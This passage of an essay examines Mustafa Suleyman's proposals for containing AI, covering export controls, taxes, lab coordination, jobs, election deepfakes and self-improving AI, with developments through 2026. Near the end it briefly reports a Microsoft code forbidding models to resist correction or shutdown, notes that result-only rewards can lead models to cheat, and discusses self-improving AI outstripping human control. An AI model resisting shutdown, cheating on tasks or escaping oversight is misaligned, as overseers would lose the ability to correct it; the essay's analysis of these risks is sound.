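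He was also unsure how much the export controls were achieving. He called them "a declaration of economic war" in the 80,000 Hours interview, and estimated that Nvidia's H800, the weaker chip then on sale in China, slowed Chinese companies by 30% to 50%. He said they could buy 50% more chips to compensate. That would offset a slowdown of a third, but offsetting a slowdown of half would take twice as many chips. He expected that being denied the next generation of chips would hurt China much more.

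He seems to have been right about computing capacity. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has only about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. The estimate compares two sites, not two countries, and doesn't show how much of the difference is due to export controls.

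Yet the best open-weight model, which is Chinese, is only about three months behind. A shortage of chips may limit how many people a company can serve or how many experiments it can run, but still leave it close to the frontier. The controls may be preserving an American lead in total computing power, but they have not achieved Suleyman's aim of stopping powerful models from spreading.

### Taxes that slow development

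The sixth of his ten steps is a higher tax on AI companies. Bartlett read it as a way to pay for retraining workers, but Suleyman gave a second reason: "Taxing things slows them down, and that's what you're looking for". These aims partly conflict, because a tax that slowed the industry would leave less to tax. Suleyman also didn't say whether he meant a tax on profits or on compute. A tax on compute would slow a company that is making losses while it builds ever larger models, but a tax on profits would hardly affect its pace.

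Bartlett objected that, if taxed, he would just move his company to Dubai or Portugal. Suleyman thought the talent would stay in the big cities for another ten years or so, and cited his own move from London to Silicon Valley in 2020, which he made because the best people were there. His argument is reasonable for a tax in the United States but poor for one in Britain, which he had left for that very reason. An American tax also would not slow Z.ai or Moonshot. Suleyman conceded that Bartlett was "totally right" in the long run and that taxation was another coordination problem.

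### A global body for stability

Each of these controls therefore depends on agreement between states. Suleyman wanted a new institution, which he called a "global technology stability function", to bring about that agreement. Bartlett compared the problem to climate change, where countries also gain by letting others make the sacrifice.

Another weakness is that the United States and China can each veto decisions of the UN Security Council, one of Suleyman's two models for the institution. A body with the same vetoes could not slow down either of the leading AI powers against its will.

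After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, President Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. The US Treasury Secretary said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, though Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements. An incident channel could be useful in a crisis, but it has no power to "introduce friction". Suleyman allowed 20 years for inventing his institution, and 17 remain.

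### Coordination between laboratories

By then Suleyman was asking companies for something more modest. He now runs Microsoft AI, which develops Microsoft's models, and on 14 September 2026, the day it published a code of conduct, he called for the leading laboratories to coordinate. *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026) quotes him: "Coordination means disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties." Such disclosure resembles the audits proposed in his book's ten steps. It doesn't slow anyone down by itself, but governments and rivals could hardly agree on limits without knowing what the models can do.

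He said the companies would still have to find a neutral third party, decide what evaluators inside a laboratory would do, set a starting date and settle the details with regulators. He had already seen one attempt at outside oversight fail. He told 80,000 Hours that he and his colleagues spent two years setting up an outside ethics board at Google, with nine members and no legal power to block anything. It collapsed within a week of its announcement, after protests over one of the appointments.

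Competition law is another difficulty, because an agreement between rivals to slow down could look like a cartel restricting supply. Herrera notes that AI executives had said they would need the government's consent. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI thought safety work need not wait for one. Four days after Suleyman's call, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claim that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. In November the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators.

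Under Suleyman's proposal, a company that discloses its models' abilities can still build as fast as it likes. The proposal should therefore be easier to defend than an agreed slowdown, but it would also do less to contain AI.

Outside scrutiny is now coming through the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The commitments are voluntary, and auditors hired by the companies themselves may not be the neutral third party Suleyman wanted. The agreement does not include Microsoft or the Chinese companies that make the strongest open-weight models.

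## Job losses, AI in election campaigns and AI that improves itself

Suleyman proposed a tax on AI companies partly to pay for retraining workers, but he and Bartlett said little about who would need retraining, or when. He gave his best-known warnings about jobs and elections elsewhere. He did tell Bartlett that some kinds of AI shouldn't exist, and his career since then has tested that position.

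### Jobs

In the interview, Suleyman gave the saying that technology always creates new jobs as an example of the pessimism aversion trap, but he didn't go on to forecast unemployment. He did say "I don't think everybody is going to be working", according to the transcript *AI is becoming more dangerous*, but he was trying to picture the world about 150 years from now.

Near the end, Bartlett asked what people would do all day in the "radical abundance" that Suleyman expected within about 30 years if containment succeeded. Suleyman called this "a good problem to have" and compared it to obesity, a problem in societies with plenty of food. He said that many people don't want to work and that AI could free them from having to. Bartlett suggested universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Suleyman had long supported the idea but doubted that it would take the form of a monthly cheque.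 He expected energy and food to become so cheap that people would depend less on income.

Cheap energy would help with food and water, but it wouldn't create more land in central London, so people would still need money for rent. And if abundance takes 30 years to arrive but a job disappears in five, the person who held it needs an income in between. A government could start paying a basic income immediately, but it couldn't make energy nearly free by next year.

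Suleyman gave a sharper warning at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, saying that in the long term, AI tools left entirely to the market are "fundamentally labor replacing tools". *DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman warns AI is a ‘fundamentally labor replacing’ tool* (Daniel, 2024) reports that he expected AI to make people more productive "for the next couple decades" and called its effect after that "an open question". He also thought that AI would make new kinds of work possible.

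By February 2026 his timescale was far shorter. He told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of people who work at a computer, such as lawyers and accountants, within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027 at the latest. Yet in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), his programme for Microsoft, he had promised AI that would "support and grow human roles, not take them away". According to the episode notes in Patel's *Microsoft AI CEO says AI threats are real*, the technology podcast *Decoder* used the title of one of its 2026 interviews with him to say that superintelligence was near but "won't take your job".

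These statements can all be true, because a job is made up of many tasks. If AI takes over 60% of an accountant's hours, each accountant can serve two and a half times as many clients, and the number of accountants stays the same only if demand for accounting grows by as much. Demand for some services might grow that much, since a lower price brings in customers who couldn't afford them before. Such growth seems unlikely in every office profession within 18 months.

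The employment data show nothing on that scale so far. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. They found that AI chatbots had no significant effect on either in any of the 11 occupations studied, and they ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reports a more worrying pattern in American payroll records. Since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. The fall was concentrated where people use AI to automate work rather than to assist with it. Higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom in technology could explain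 part of the fall, though the pattern remained in comparisons of workers within the same firms.

The two findings are compatible, because a company that needs fewer juniors can stop hiring them without cutting anyone's pay or hours, and a study of people who already have jobs would miss this. But both studies used data from before the AI agents of 2026, which can carry out long tasks alone. More recent evidence is less direct. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour had grown by 2.1% in a year, at the low end for the past two years. If companies were already producing the same work with far fewer office staff, growth should be much higher.

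### Elections

Suleyman called for a ban on AI in election campaigns in an article for Fortune on 5 September 2023, the day after the interview, and Axios reported the same view that week. People often link the call with the interview, but it isn't in the transcript.

He asked readers to imagine a video, released three days before an election, in which a presidential candidate uses a racist slur. The campaign denies it, but voters believe the video, swing states change sides and the opponent wins. The video turns out to be a deepfake, a realistic forgery made with AI that can fool even the best detection software.

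His remedy was much broader than the example. He called for "explicitly and promptly banning the use of AI and chatbots in electioneering", beginning with the 2024 election, with "No ifs or buts". He didn't define the use of AI, which includes a volunteer drafting an email with a chatbot or software sorting a list of donors. One of his warning signs was a politician in India who appeared to speak several local dialects. That could mislead people, but it could also let voters hear a candidate's real message in their own language.

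The ban also wouldn't do much about the video he described. The forger might be anonymous or abroad, and Suleyman worried about "rogue states", which wouldn't obey an American election law. If no software can tell that a video is fake, a regulator is unlikely to prove it in three days.

He had been calmer about deepfakes when Bartlett asked about criminals imitating a relative's voice to get money. Suleyman said that people had learned to spot email scams and would adapt again, with banks checking a request through three or four separate channels. He may have had good reason to treat elections differently, since an election can't be delayed while voters check what is real, the way a bank can delay a payment.

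Something close to his scenario happened within the month. Two days before Slovakia's election of 30 September 2023, a fake recording circulated in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of a liberal party, seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party lost, but nobody has shown that the recording caused the defeat, and the winning party had led most polls for months.

The many elections of 2024 gave little support to the larger fear. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, found no intent to deceive in half of the cases, such as campaigns translating speeches and people making jokes. They judged that anyone could have produced the deceptive ones cheaply without AI, for instance by editing a real clip. Their collection includes only known deepfakes, so it might have missed a forgery as good as the one Suleyman imagined.

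AI may sway voters more through conversation than through forgery. In December 2025 *Nature* published *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, in which Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. Among 2,306 Americans before the 2024 vote, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was roughly four times the effect earlier research had found for video advertisements. A chatbot arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters about 10 points.

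*Science* published a much larger study the same day, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In it, nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and telling it how to argue made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual made little difference. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, and more of those claims were wrong.

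Suleyman had feared "targeted, adaptive misinformation". These results support his worry about misinformation better than his worry about targeting. A campaign would probably achieve less than the researchers did, because they paid people to take part, while a campaign would first have to get undecided voters to talk to its chatbot. People can also shift on an opinion scale without changing their vote. Still, very few votes can decide a close election, and a chatbot can hold millions of conversations at once.

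The First Amendment gives political speech its strongest protection, which makes a ban as wide as Suleyman's difficult under American law. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI content about candidates in the months before an election. The man who challenged it had made a parody video of Kamala Harris. The law covered only deceptive material, so a ban on all use of AI in campaigns would be much harder to defend.

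The United States therefore went into the 2026 midterm elections without a federal ban. More than half of the states had laws on political deepfakes, but many of these laws only require a label. The parties had already begun to experiment with deepfakes. In October 2025 the Senate Republicans' campaign committee published one of Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, saying words he had really said to a reporter, but not on camera. It is unclear whether a law against deception would cover a real quotation in a fake video. Suleyman's ban clearly would, which is the main advantage of a rule without exceptions.

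### Autonomy and self-improvement

In the interview, Suleyman proposed prohibiting military robots with lethal force and AI that improves itself online without human oversight. He told Bartlett that autonomy of this kind is a capability "we should not be pursuing".

Bartlett asked whether that included self-driving cars. Suleyman exempted them because they operate in a limited physical setting, their components are constantly monitored, and repeated tests can show that they behave as intended. A weapon, by contrast, faces a new enemy every time. So his objection is to systems that nobody can test properly in the conditions they will meet. Self-improving AI does worst by this standard, because each round of changes produces an untested system.

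Governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, but did not decide whether the rules would be binding, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*.

The other danger is what researchers call recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then does the same. Suleyman thought it likely that in 30 or 50 years such a system would "outstrip our ability to act", and he wanted people to step back before then. Part of the process has arrived much sooner. By October 2026 AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of the changes, so this isn't the unsupervised improvement that he wanted to rule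 out, though companies have good reason to increase the remaining 12%.

Suleyman has also changed his own forecasts. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’* that Suleyman now expects models to exceed human performance by 2028 at the latest.

### Building what he warns about

Suleyman told Bartlett that the best way to show how to make safe AI is to make it, and admitted that this was "full of contradictions". Bartlett asked whether working with the models had made him less afraid. Suleyman said "Yes and no", because it had done so only for the short term.

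He also pointed out that Inflection was a public benefit corporation and said its directors could be liable if they neglected their duty to the public. He presented this as a small step rather than a solution.

In March 2024, less than seven months after the interview, Suleyman moved with Simonyan and most of Inflection's staff to Microsoft, an ordinary company without Inflection's legal duty. Inflection turned to selling AI to businesses, which ended its attempt to show how a safe frontier company works before it had shown much. The move also exposed a weakness in Inflection's legal form, which doesn't bind the people who make a company valuable if they leave.

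When Suleyman first worked at Microsoft, the company's deal with OpenAI barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at all tasks) on its own and capped the computation it could use to train a model, according to Fortune (2025). Suleyman had urged limits on computation in his interview with Bartlett, but after Microsoft renegotiated the deal, he said of the cap that "for a company of our scale, that's a big limitation". But the cap was a commercial term that restricted only Microsoft, and he had told Bartlett that there was no use in one party slowing down if others raced ahead.

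With the cap gone, Suleyman announced a new team in November 2025 to build what he called "humanist superintelligence". A superintelligence would far exceed human performance. The humanist kind, as he describes it, would work on particular problems, with "real restrictions on autonomy", and remain under human control. He told Semafor that the alternative, accelerating at all costs, would be a "crazy suicide mission". *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Microsoft would put control ahead of maximum capability. *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (Axios, 2025) describes the announcement as a sign that Microsoft meant to catch up in the race. Suleyman rejected the idea of a race but conceded that less safe systems might be able to develop faster than his.

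The plan depends on whether narrow systems can deliver most of the benefits. His best evidence is a medical system, MAI-DxO, which solved 85% of very difficult published cases, compared with about 20% for doctors. The doctors worked without colleagues or reference books, which makes the gap look larger than it would be in a hospital. More importantly, MAI-DxO got that score by directing a general-purpose model from OpenAI, so the narrow system was safe to use partly because another company had built a broad one. Another of his three main applications, an AI companion to help everyone learn, act and feel supported, is hardly narrow.

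He wrote that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer to how people could contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than they are, or align it, which means making it care enough about people not to harm them. Because such a system would keep changing, people would have to do this "constantly, in perpetuity".

Microsoft then drafted a code of conduct for its models, which it opened to public comment on 14 September 2026 in Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). Under the draft, a model must never resist correction or shutdown and must communicate in ways that people can understand, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). If a model breaks the code while completing a task, the task counts as a failure. This last rule is sensible because rewarding a model only for results can encourage cheating. The 37-page draft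 is meant to guide models from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026), so it's too early to know whether Microsoft can train a model to follow it.

In November 2026 his warnings became more urgent. *Really, really nervous* (Abhijith M B, 2026) reports that he called AI that improves AI a dangerous capability, while Microsoft was racing towards the frontier and adding AI agents to Windows 11. On 25 November he posted that the industry was crossing a threshold and had to put safety and alignment research first, according to IT之家's *微软AI负责人警告：我们正跨越危险门槛* (2026). The bans he wanted in 2023 would not cover an agent that books a meeting. But the website that hosts Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* also advertises an "agentic" model for writing software, and AI that writes software well is an early step towards AI that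 builds AI.

Five days after that post, he told Axios that "if we can’t align it we should not build it" and that in that case "we should stop entirely", according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026). Open Magazine's *Inside the Rise of Mustafa Suleyman, the Man Steering Microsoft’s AI Conscience* calls a similar pledge he made in December 2025 unusually explicit. The pledge goes further than his answer to Bartlett because it sets a condition under which building AI would no longer be the right way to make it safe.

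If nobody knows how to align a system that keeps improving itself, the condition already rules out building one. Suleyman could reply that his limited version is different and that Microsoft can align it, but somebody would have to check that. In his 2025 programme he asked how certain people could be of keeping control, "and who makes that assessment?", but he didn't answer. If Microsoft makes the assessment, the company that would lose most by stopping would decide whether to stop.
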